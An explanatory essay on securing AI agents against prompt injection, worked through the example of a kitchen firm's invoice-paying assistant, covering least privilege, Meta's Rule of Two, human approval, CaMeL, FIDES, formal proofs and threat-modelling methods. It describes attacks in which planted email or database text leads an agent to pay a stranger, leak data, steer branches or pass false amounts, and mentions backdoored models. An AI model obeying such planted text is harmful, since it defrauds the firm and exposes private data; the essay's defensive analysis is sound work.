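Even a good filter will mostly flag honest emails, because attacks are rare. Suppose the kitchen firm receives 300 emails a day and one in 10,000 is hostile. If its filter catches 95% of hostile emails and flags 1% of honest ones, it will flag about three emails a day, and only about one flag in 100 will be a real attack. Staff will probably stop reading the flags. The filter will also miss one hostile email in 20, which is why Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security.

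### Least privilege

If the firm can rely on neither training nor filtering, it has to ask what a hijacked assistant could do. David C's article for Britain's NCSC, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker uses the assistant's tools directly. Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task needs, so an assistant that answers questions about opening hours should have no payment tool.

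David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't pay the firm's bills, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

Ordinary logins are too coarse to limit an agent to the actions its owner has authorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent has authority to take. With the kitchen firm's bank login, an agent can pay anybody, though the owner has authorised only payments that match an order. If the payment tool itself checked each payment against an order, the agent would have less power to make unauthorised payments.

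Developers can also limit a system's access for each task. In a defence called Tool Filter, a model picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, and the software switches off the others. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut successful attacks from 152 to 20 in tests. It helps less when the task and the attack need the same tool, as when a stranger sends a false invoice to an assistant whose job is to pay invoices.

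### Two out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns least privilege into a rule of thumb. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers agents that do damage without sending data out. The kitchen firm's assistant has all three properties. The owner could split it into an invoice reader and a payer. The invoice reader would see emails and orders but could not pay or send anything, while the payer could use the bank but would never read email. The invoice reader would pass on only an invoice number and an amount, and the payer would look up the account in the firm's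 own records.

The split fails if the payer also loads free-text notes that the reader wrote, because the stranger's words would then reach the payer through those notes. Even with a proper split, the stranger may still trick the reader into passing on a false amount. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of an attack and does not expect it to stop every attack.

### Asking a person first

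If an agent needs all three properties, Meta wants it supervised, for instance by having a person approve its actions. OpenAI's browser agent likewise asks for approval before completing a purchase or sending an email.

People who review an assistant's actions get tired. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues add that attackers can deceive the reviewer. Neither paper measures how often either happens, but the number of requests surely matters. If the assistant makes 200 payments a month and asks about all of them, the bookkeeper will soon approve without looking. If it asks only about the four that go to new accounts, the bookkeeper has time to phone each supplier on the number in the firm's own files.

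Exactly what the person approves also matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that reads an email, gets its user Alice to approve a reply, and sends it. If her approval covers the next use of the email tool, whatever the message, a planted instruction can take effect between the approval and the sending. The agent then emails Alice's private data to the attacker, which uses up the approval, so the software blocks her real reply.

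If Alice approves the exact text, the attacker's message goes out only if it matches what she approved. Dongol shows that even this leaks a little to someone who can time the replies, because they can work out whether the private data happened to match the reply. The kitchen firm's bookkeeper should therefore approve an amount and an account number on a screen that the assistant does not control.

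### A plan written before anyone reads the email

In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". It builds on Willison's earlier "dual LLM" design, in which a privileged model plans and uses tools while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program. For the request "pay Marlow Worktops' latest invoice", the plan might be:

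```
email   = latest_email(sender="Marlow Worktops")
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("What is the total?", email)
account = supplier_record("Marlow Worktops").account
pay(account, amount)
```

*CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, and TechSpot describe how CaMeL handles a plan like this:

1. The privileged model reads the bookkeeper's request and the list of tools, then writes the program. It never sees the email.
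2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the total. It may obey a planted instruction, but all it can do is give a wrong answer.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its tags, so `amount` is marked as coming from the email.
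5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their tags. If the check fails, CaMeL can block the call or ask the user.

The email cannot add a step, because the program already exists when the email arrives. But a fixed plan is not enough. If the program had taken the account number from the invoice, the stranger could have redirected the money without changing the plan. The tags let a policy refuse any account number that came from an outside email. Similarly, the reader tags let a policy stop the assistant from sending the customer list to anyone who isn't allowed to see it.

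### What the fixed plan costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while completing a comparable share of tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop in completed tasks with newer models on a harder job, in which a lead agent hands work to several others. Across five models and 112 tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

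One drawback is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a document it hasn't seen, so somebody must first describe exactly what each tool returns. Stronger models seem to cope better, which suggests that this drawback will shrink.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a weakness in CaMeL. They built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarising some job applications. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The lead agent never read the instruction, but it pasted the summary, with the instruction in it, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so it trusted the planted text and wrote a plan that included an extra email.

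Their repair gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned. They ran 949 attacks on each of the five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded with no defence, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with the two channels. They had switched the policies off, so these results come from the fixed plans alone. The benchmark's attacks are fairly weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted every one without any defence. The zero success rate therefore adds little to the case for the repair, which rests on its design.

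*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that even the restricted form of Python used for the plans has features that make them hard to check before they run. CaMeLoT does this check with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a similar system called FIDES. It labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Combined data takes the stricter label. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document and Bob, Cy and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a summary of both. Software then lets an agent take an important action only if no untrusted data has influenced that choice, and send data only to people allowed to read it.

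These rules severely limit an ordinary agent, because one outside email makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text behind a variable name and lets the planning model see the rest. If the planner needs information from the hidden text, it can query a quarantined model whose answer is restricted, for example to yes or no, which leaves little room for a planted instruction.

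| Agent, running on GPT-4o | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with the rules | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, without the rules | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with the rules | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

*Results on AgentDojo. The task columns give the share completed when nobody was attacking.*

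Hiding the text accounted for much of the drop in successful attacks, but only the rules brought the number to zero. With the rules in place, the system could no longer complete about half of the banking and Slack tasks. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, made better use of the variables and completed 68% of the travel tasks.

The zeros also depend on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. A firm has to guess which of its data an attacker could reach.

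### What the proofs cover

The strongest argument for these designs is that researchers can prove guarantees that hold however clever the planted text is. Each proof covers a particular kind of harm and depends on assumptions about the software around the model.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that the system treats as trusted. In its example, an assistant sends an email whose subject and text must be trusted, so a planted instruction cannot alter either. The policy lets the recipient's address come from an untrusted email, so the proof does not protect the address.

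Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES prevents direct flows of secret data to people not allowed to read it. An observer might still learn something from the agent's choice and order of tools, or from timing. Blocking those hints would require forbidding almost every outside action after the agent has read anything secret, which they consider too restrictive.

Dongol uses a different standard. A useful assistant discloses some things on purpose, so he compares it with an imaginary copy that runs the same plan but never obeys planted text. The assistant is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the copy wouldn't also reveal. Suppose Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A planted instruction to send the calendar gains the attacker nothing, because he could have got it by requesting a meeting. If the instruction also gets him her password reset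 code, the assistant fails the test.

He then gives a computer-checked proof that an assistant meets this standard if software permanently withdraws every tool that planted text could misuse as soon as the assistant reads anything untrusted. The withdrawal must be immediate because if the assistant reads the email, then a secret, and only then loses its email tool, a planted instruction can act before the tool is withdrawn. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call, that the attacker can't time the agent's steps, and that every tool call passes through the monitoring software. It also assumes that nothing from an untrusted email survives into a new session, which is untrue of an assistant with long-term memory.

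An assistant that gives up its tools after reading an email cannot reply to it. As Dongol notes, software that refuses every action would also pass the test, so a firm has to measure usefulness separately. His proof covers only leaks, so it does not rule out a hijacked assistant paying a stranger without revealing anything.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) covers a case closer to payments. Its example is an agent that tests a client's website for weaknesses. The operator writes a contract that lists which addresses the agent may contact, which actions it may take and where it may send its findings, and limits it to 10,000 requests. A monitor checks each action before it happens and blocks the 10,001st request, whatever the reason for it. The guarantee therefore holds even if the model has a backdoor or an outsider has hijacked it. It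 fails if any action can bypass the monitor, and it doesn't prevent harm that the contract allows. If the kitchen firm's contract allows payments of up to £5,000 to any account, the monitor will allow a £5,000 payment to a thief.

### False information that changes no plan

An attacker who can't change an assistant's actions can still change the information it uses. Costa and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One email contains an instruction to the quarantined model to write an empty summary, so the assistant follows its plan exactly but sends a useless message. In a similar example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, text planted in a calendar changes the schedule that an assistant sends to its user's boss.

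At the kitchen firm, the CaMeL plan takes the account number from the firm's records, so a stranger can't redirect the payment. But the amount comes from the email. A dishonest supplier could still get the quarantined model to report £7,100 for an invoice of £1,700, and the firm could overpay unless the payment tool compares the amount with the order. A policy could refuse all untrusted amounts, but then the assistant could never use the figure printed on an invoice to pay it.

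Untrusted data can also affect which of the plan's existing steps run. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. If the plan pays urgent invoices today and the rest on Friday, a supplier can get paid today by writing "urgent". The restricted answers in FIDES have the same limit. A yes or no can't carry a planted instruction, but if the question is whether an invoice looks genuine, a false yes may be enough for the fraud to succeed.

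These designs also assume that the user is honest, so they do nothing against an employee who uses a jailbreak. Costa and colleagues further assume that the model, system prompt and tool descriptions are trustworthy, so their threat model excludes attacks by suppliers and insiders who could tamper with them.

### Can prompt injection be cured?

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection was, by separating commands from data. The SQL fix became common only after a decade of break-ins, and he fears AI will follow the same pattern. Two weeks later, in December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it with scams on the web. It called deterministic guarantees, which do not depend on chance, "challenging".

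Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL broke with two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". For one flow, CaMeL resembles the fix for SQL injection, because no model handles both the plan and the email. The proofs give similar protection to other flows.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is specific. Nobody in the dispute shows that a model can be made impossible to fool, and CaMeL's quarantined model is as easy to fool as any other. David C himself recommends limiting a system's actions with ordinary software and cites CaMeL as an early example. The remaining dispute is over how much useful work an agent can do within such limits.

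Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, but that agents built for narrower jobs can. OpenAI was writing about a browser agent, which has to decide its next click from the page it has just read. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by whether the right steps depend on what the agent reads. Only 5% of the office tasks did, compared with 44% of the banking tasks, some of which tell the agent to open a file and follow the instructions inside. The steps for paying a supplier's invoice against an order on file don't depend on what the agent reads, so the kitchen firm could set the plan in advance. If the owner instead tells the assistant to deal with whatever comes in, the firm can't set a plan in advance, and a stranger's email will help to decide what the assistant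 does.

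## How is a threat model for an AI system written, step by step?

To choose sensibly between a fixed plan, a filter and a cap on payments, the kitchen firm needs a threat model. Many teams write one by answering four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant and former Microsoft engineer, refined between 2006 and 2014:

1. What are we working on? The team describes the system and its purpose.
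2. What can go wrong? The team looks for threats.
3. What are we going to do about it? The team chooses a response to each threat.
4. Did we do a good job? The team checks its own work.

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, warns against rewording the questions. People often ask "What are we building?" instead, which invites a team to reopen every past decision rather than examine the part it is changing now. He wants each team to study its own part and, ideally, share its findings with the others. Microsoft reports in its guidance on threat modelling for AI that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components, which a team looking only at its own part could easily miss. The kitchen firm is small enough to examine the whole system at once.

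### What are we working on?

Stellar's *How do we model threats?*, a guide for software developers, recommends answering this question with a description of how the system is used and a diagram showing how data flows through it and where one part trusts another. In the owner's description, the assistant answers suppliers' emails, pays invoices that match an order on file, and pays a new bank account only after the bookkeeper has approved it.

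Microsoft advises starting with assets rather than attacks, and says that teams often under-protect abstract ones such as trust. The owner lists the firm's money, its supplier records, its customer list and the bookkeeper's ability to rely on what the assistant tells her. Microsoft also asks what the system should never do, so he adds four rules:

- It never pays an account that the bookkeeper has not approved.
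- It never pays more than the order says.
- It never sends the customer list outside the firm.
- It never reports a payment wrongly or leaves one out.

He then traces where the assistant's information comes from.

| Information | Who can write it | What the assistant uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and attachments | Anyone | Reading amounts, account numbers and requests |
| Order files | Staff, who sometimes save attachments there | Checking that an invoice matches an order |
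| Supplier notes | The assistant | Deciding whether an account is new |
| System prompt | The owner and whoever maintains it | Every conversation |
| Model | The developer | Every answer |

The mailbox is an obvious trust boundary. The supplier notes are a less obvious one because only the assistant writes them, but it copies account numbers into them from emails. If a stranger gets his account number into the notes this month, the assistant will treat the account as an old one next month and won't ask for approval. The owner's main protection against fraud therefore depends on a record that outsiders can influence. Microsoft warns that trust assumptions "quietly accumulate" as software fetches, stores and reuses text.

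### What can go wrong?

Next, the owner lists the people who might attack. In November 2026, NIST published a draft new edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which still sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The table below adds persistence, meaning how long the attacker is likely to keep trying.

| Adversary | Position | Knowledge | Goal | Persistence |
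|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal who scatters bait | Emails thousands of firms | Popular assistants, but not this one | Any payment | One try per firm |
| Fraudster who has chosen this firm | Emails the firm | The system prompt and the suppliers' names | A payment to his account | Weeks, after practising on a copy |
| Dishonest supplier | Sends invoices that staff expect | The firm's orders and habits | Overpayment | As long as the firm buys from him |
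| Fitter | Uses the assistant every day | How it replies and what it refuses | A payment to himself | Months, if nobody notices |
| Author of an add-on | Has code inside the system | The add-on, but not the firm | Money or data from any user | Until somebody removes the add-on |
| Maintainer of the system prompt | Can rewrite the rules | The whole set-up | A payment to an accomplice | One edit may be enough |

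The assistant itself also belongs in the table. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, argues that designers should treat a language model as a potential threat actor and deny it anything they would deny an attacker. The assistant can reach the mailbox, the files, the notes and the bank, and its goal could be whatever the last persuasive email told it to do. This row is useful because it applies however the model came to misbehave, whether through a jailbreak, planted text, a backdoor or a mistake that no attacker caused.

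The owner excludes theft of the model's weights and deliberate sabotage by the model's developer from the threat model because he could detect neither. He writes down that reason so that nobody later assumes he checked for them.

### An attack tree for a false payment

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into ways of reaching it. Some branches succeed if any one of their parts does, and others succeed only if all of them do.

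```
The firm's money reaches the attacker (any of A, B or C)

A. The assistant pays the attacker's account (all of 1 to 3)
   1. The account number reaches the assistant
   2. The assistant tries to pay it
   3. The approval rule fails (any of a to c)
      a. The bookkeeper approves by mistake
      b. The account is already in the notes
      c. Somebody has removed the rule from the system prompt

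B. The assistant overpays a genuine supplier (any of 1 to 3)
   1. The invoice shows more than the order
   2. The supplier bills the same order twice
   3. The supplier bills for goods he never delivered

C. The attacker does not need the assistant (any of 1 or 2)
   1. He steals the bank login
   2. He talks the bookkeeper into paying him
```

Drawing branch B exposes a gap in the owner's description. The assistant pays any invoice that matches an order on file, and a second invoice for the same worktop would match too.

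The tree also helps with estimates. If an attack needs several steps, the owner can multiply the probabilities of those steps, provided each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 hostile emails reach the assistant each month, 1% of them make it request a payment, and the bookkeeper approves half of those requests by mistake.

20 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1 false payments a month, or 1.2 a year

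If such payments happen at random, the firm has about a 70% chance of at least one in any year. An approval rate of half is plausible because the bookkeeper is reading a request written by the assistant, and the stranger's email may have told the assistant to say that the supplier has already confirmed the change by phone.

The average understates the risk from a fraudster who targets this firm. If he practises on a copy of the system until his email works half the time, that email adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 expected false payments, as much as two and a half months of ordinary hostile mail. The calculation also covers only route 3a, so the true figure for branch A is higher.

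### What are we going to do about it?

Shostack lists four possible responses to a risk: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to somebody else. He adds that threat modelling should produce a list of work to do, and that teams shouldn't count the repairs as part of its cost.

The owner's most important change is a list of approved payees, which the payment tool checks before every payment. Only the bookkeeper can add a name, on a screen that the assistant can't use, and she must first phone the supplier on a number from the firm's own files. The notes, the system prompt and anything the assistant says about approval don't affect the check, so the list closes routes 3a, 3b and 3c.

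An email can now succeed only if it leads the bookkeeper to put a false account on the list. If 1% of 20 hostile emails prompt such a request, and she skips the phone call one time in 20, the result is

20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.01 a month, or about one false payment every eight years.

The list does not block branch B, because a dishonest supplier is already on it. The owner therefore has the payment tool compare each amount with the order and mark the order as paid, which stops overcharging and double billing. A supplier could still bill for worktops he never delivered, using the right account, amount and order number. This fraud would also work on a human clerk, and no check on the assistant would catch it, so the tool also requires a delivery note signed by someone who has seen the goods.

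| Threat | Response | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to an unapproved account | List of payees, enforced by the payment tool | Mitigate |
| False account number in the notes | The assistant stops storing account numbers | Eliminate |
| Overcharging and double billing | The tool checks the order | Mitigate |
| Goods that never arrived | Signed delivery note | Mitigate |
| Stolen bank login | Insurance | Transfer |
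| Planted behaviour in the model | Monthly cap on payments | Accept losses up to the cap |

Microsoft also advises designing detection and response in advance. Every Friday, the bookkeeper will compare the bank's own statement with the orders, and she has a number to ring if they don't match.

### Did we do a good job?

Shostack's fourth question began as a largely mechanical check that the team had a diagram, had found some threats and had fixed the problems. A more demanding check turns the threat model into claims that a test could disprove. The owner's main claim is that no email can make the assistant pay an account that isn't on the list.

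Ordinary software enforces this rule, so the best test leaves the model out. A tester takes the assistant's place, with its login and all its tools, and tries to pay an unlisted account. The tester might try paying it directly, editing a listed supplier's details, reusing an old approval or adding a payee. The claim is false if any attempt succeeds. If they all fail, the firm has evidence that the rule holds however persuasive an email is, although the tester may have missed a route.

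The estimate that 1% of hostile emails trigger a payment request depends on the model, so testing it takes many attempts. The owner could feed 300 saved hostile emails, about 15 months' worth, to a copy of the assistant that has no access to the bank. If the true rate is 1%, he should expect about three requests, with only about a 1% chance of eight or more, so he should discard his estimate if he sees that many. The test covers only emails he has already received, and a skilled fraudster would probably succeed more often.

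Some tests have to run over several sessions. For example, the tester might plant a false account number by email, close the session, and send a genuine invoice a week later to see what the assistant does. The owner can't rely on published scores for these attacks. Chu surveyed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues say a report on such a test should include the adversary's capability, the behaviour caused, the success rate, the objective violated, the impact and a recommended fix. For example, the tester might write that a stranger who could only send email got a false account number into the notes in 6 of 40 tries. The tester could add that the assistant then paid that account in all six cases with the payee list switched off and in none with it on. Without both payment results, the owner couldn't tell whether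 the list or the model had protected him.

The owner can also estimate how many threats he has missed. Suppose he and the bookkeeper list threats separately. He finds 10, she finds 12, and 6 appear on both lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from this kind of overlap, and the same formula gives 10 × 12 / 6 = 20 threats in all. Together they have found 16, so about four are missing. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent. If both people worked from the same checklist, they would tend to miss the same things, and the estimate would be too low.

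### Four methods on the same firm

Many teams answer "What can go wrong?" with a ready-made method. STRIDE, developed at Microsoft in 1999, lists six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team considers each kind of threat for each part of its diagram.

*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, sorts attacks on AI systems into 16 tactics, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. The OWASP foundation publishes lists of the main security risks in software. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced its list for AI agents.

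| Method | Threats it helps the owner find | Threats he could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE (1999) | A stranger posing as a supplier, altered notes, an email that gains the power to make payments | Double billing, since the supplier is genuine and nobody has altered anything |
| Attack tree | Double billing, a stolen login, a phone call to the bookkeeper | Theft of the customer list, until he draws another tree |
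| ATLAS (July 2026) | Instructions hidden in emails or scanned invoices, changes to the agent's settings | The approval rule's dependence on the assistant's own notes |
| OWASP's list for agents (December 2025) | A hijacked goal, poisoned memory, a bookkeeper misled by a confident request | Double billing, and frauds that don't involve the assistant |

STRIDE depends heavily on the diagram. A team that draws the assistant as one box has no reason to consider who could tamper with the assistant's notes. Shostack has written a book about STRIDE, but he thinks people who don't know it should be able to take part in threat modelling.

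ATLAS is the most detailed of the four. One of its techniques, "Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application", closely fits the kitchen firm. It covers instructions that attackers plant through email, shared documents and images of invoices, and that can stay in the victim's system for a long time. Another technique is changing an agent's configuration, for example to switch off human approval. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains that each technique has a maturity label, and that the lowest, "feasible", means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The configuration technique has the middle label, "demonstrated". The labels help the owner rank threats, but the catalogue doesn't describe his approval rule, so he would have to work out for himself that the notes undermine it.

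OWASP's list is the quickest to use and the best for identifying risks from human error. Its ninth entry covers confident, polished explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions, which is why the owner estimated the bookkeeper's approval rate to be as high as half. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say none of the ten risks are theoretical, but they name examples for only six, not including the ninth.

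Methods also work well together. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, by matching attacks to ATLAS techniques and then drawing how they fit together, which showed which steps attackers depended on. Every route in branches A and B of the kitchen firm's tree passes through the payment tool, so most of the owner's changes are there. For a firm of this size, it would probably be enough to draw a tree for each important asset and then read through OWASP's ten entries. ATLAS is more useful to a tester who needs to imitate an attacker.

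### Do these methods find more real flaws?

OWASP publishes a separate top ten for applications built on language models, and according to OWASP (2026), the project tested its experts' opinions for the 2026 edition against thousands of real-world incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although relatively few incidents of it were recorded. The experts may overrate it, or victims may seldom find out what happened. The kitchen firm, for example, would find a wrong payment in its accounts but might never trace it to an email.

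This check gives some evidence of whether the list ranks risks sensibly, but not of whether a team finds more flaws with the list than without it. To measure that, researchers could plant known flaws in several systems, give half the teams the method, and count the flaws each team found, its false alarms and the hours it spent. Shostack suggests indirect signs of success that a company can track over time, such as less rework and fewer problems in penetration tests or incident reports. These are easy to collect but ambiguous, since a fall in reported problems could also mean that the testers had become less thorough.

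### Lists contain only known attacks

The catalogues change quickly. ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with outside companies contributed more than 45 new ones, and that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. A team that worked through ATLAS last year has therefore not considered some of the attacks it now lists.

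A catalogue can also describe each technique correctly and still be a poor guide to danger. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking activity and matched their actions to MITRE ATT&CK, an older catalogue of attacks on computer systems generally. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques barely distinguished them. How late in an attack they used AI was more informative. These attackers used AI to attack other systems rather than attacking AI, so the study is only indirect evidence about ATLAS.

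Chu objects to sorting attacks by type, because a designer can't learn from the type which component is vulnerable or how long the attack takes to appear. He instead sorts them into a grid of seven layers of an agent system by four timescales. Seven of the 28 cells had no published defence, and three of those seven contained documented attacks. Chu assigned the papers to cells by himself, so the counts are uncertain, but an empty cell is a useful prompt for a team that has been thinking only about single emails.

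The best protection against unknown attacks is to make claims that don't depend on how the attack works. The payee list works the same way whether the model followed a hidden instruction, a backdoor or a trick nobody has invented yet. But nccdavid concedes that the safest design, in which a model only answers the user and can't reach data or change anything, has limited uses. A firm that wants its assistant to pay bills has to give it some access, and the lists still help there.

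### The probabilities are guesses

The estimate of 1.2 false payments a year looks more precise than it is. If the number of hostile emails could be from 5 to 50 a month, the share that trigger a request from 0.2% to 5%, and the approval rate from 20% to 80%, the result could be from 0.024 to 24 a year, a thousandfold range.

The owner can still make a decision, because he needs to know only whether false payments are frequent enough to justify the payee list. Suppose the list takes £300 a year of the bookkeeper's time and an average fraud costs £4,000. On the earlier figures, the list prevents nine in ten false payments, so it pays for itself if the firm would otherwise suffer more than about one false payment every 12 years. The list would still be worth having if his estimate were 14 times too high, but not if the true rate were at the very bottom of the range.

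Microsoft recommends ranking risks by impact instead of the usual impact multiplied by likelihood, at least for systems used on a massive scale. Something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day worldwide, and people too easily dismiss it as unlikely. Microsoft suggests using likelihood to choose the kind of response, with people handling rare, severe failures and automatic controls handling frequent ones.

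The multiplication works as long as it includes the number of interactions. If the company that sells the assistant has 10,000 customers like the kitchen firm, 1.2 false payments a year for each add up to about 33 a day. Microsoft's advice matters more for losses that a victim can't recover from. A £90,000 payment that happens once in 100 years costs £900 a year on average, less than the £1,000 a year from a £4,000 fraud every four years, but it might close the firm. That alone makes the monthly cap worth having.

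### Systems change after the analysis

A threat model can become outdated when the system changes, for example when the developer replaces the AI model, the owner connects the assistant to his calendar, or staff start saving new kinds of file. Shostack recommends analysing each change as the team makes it, and he cites another practitioner's rule, "Threat model every story", where a story is a small piece of planned work.

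The kitchen firm has no software team, so the owner could use a simpler method and note beside each claim what it depends on. The 1% estimate depends on the model, the system prompt and the skill of current attackers, so it is out of date when any of them changes. The claim about unlisted accounts depends on the payment tool and on who can edit the list, so a new model doesn't affect it. If he connects the calendar, anyone who can send an invitation can write to the assistant. This adds a route to step 1 of branch A, but the payee list still blocks step 3.

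The riskiest change might look like a convenience, such as an update to the banking software that lets the assistant add payees itself. The list of approved payees would then no longer protect the firm, even though nobody had attacked it. After every update to the payment tool, the owner should have a tester try again to pay an unlisted account, which takes about an hour.
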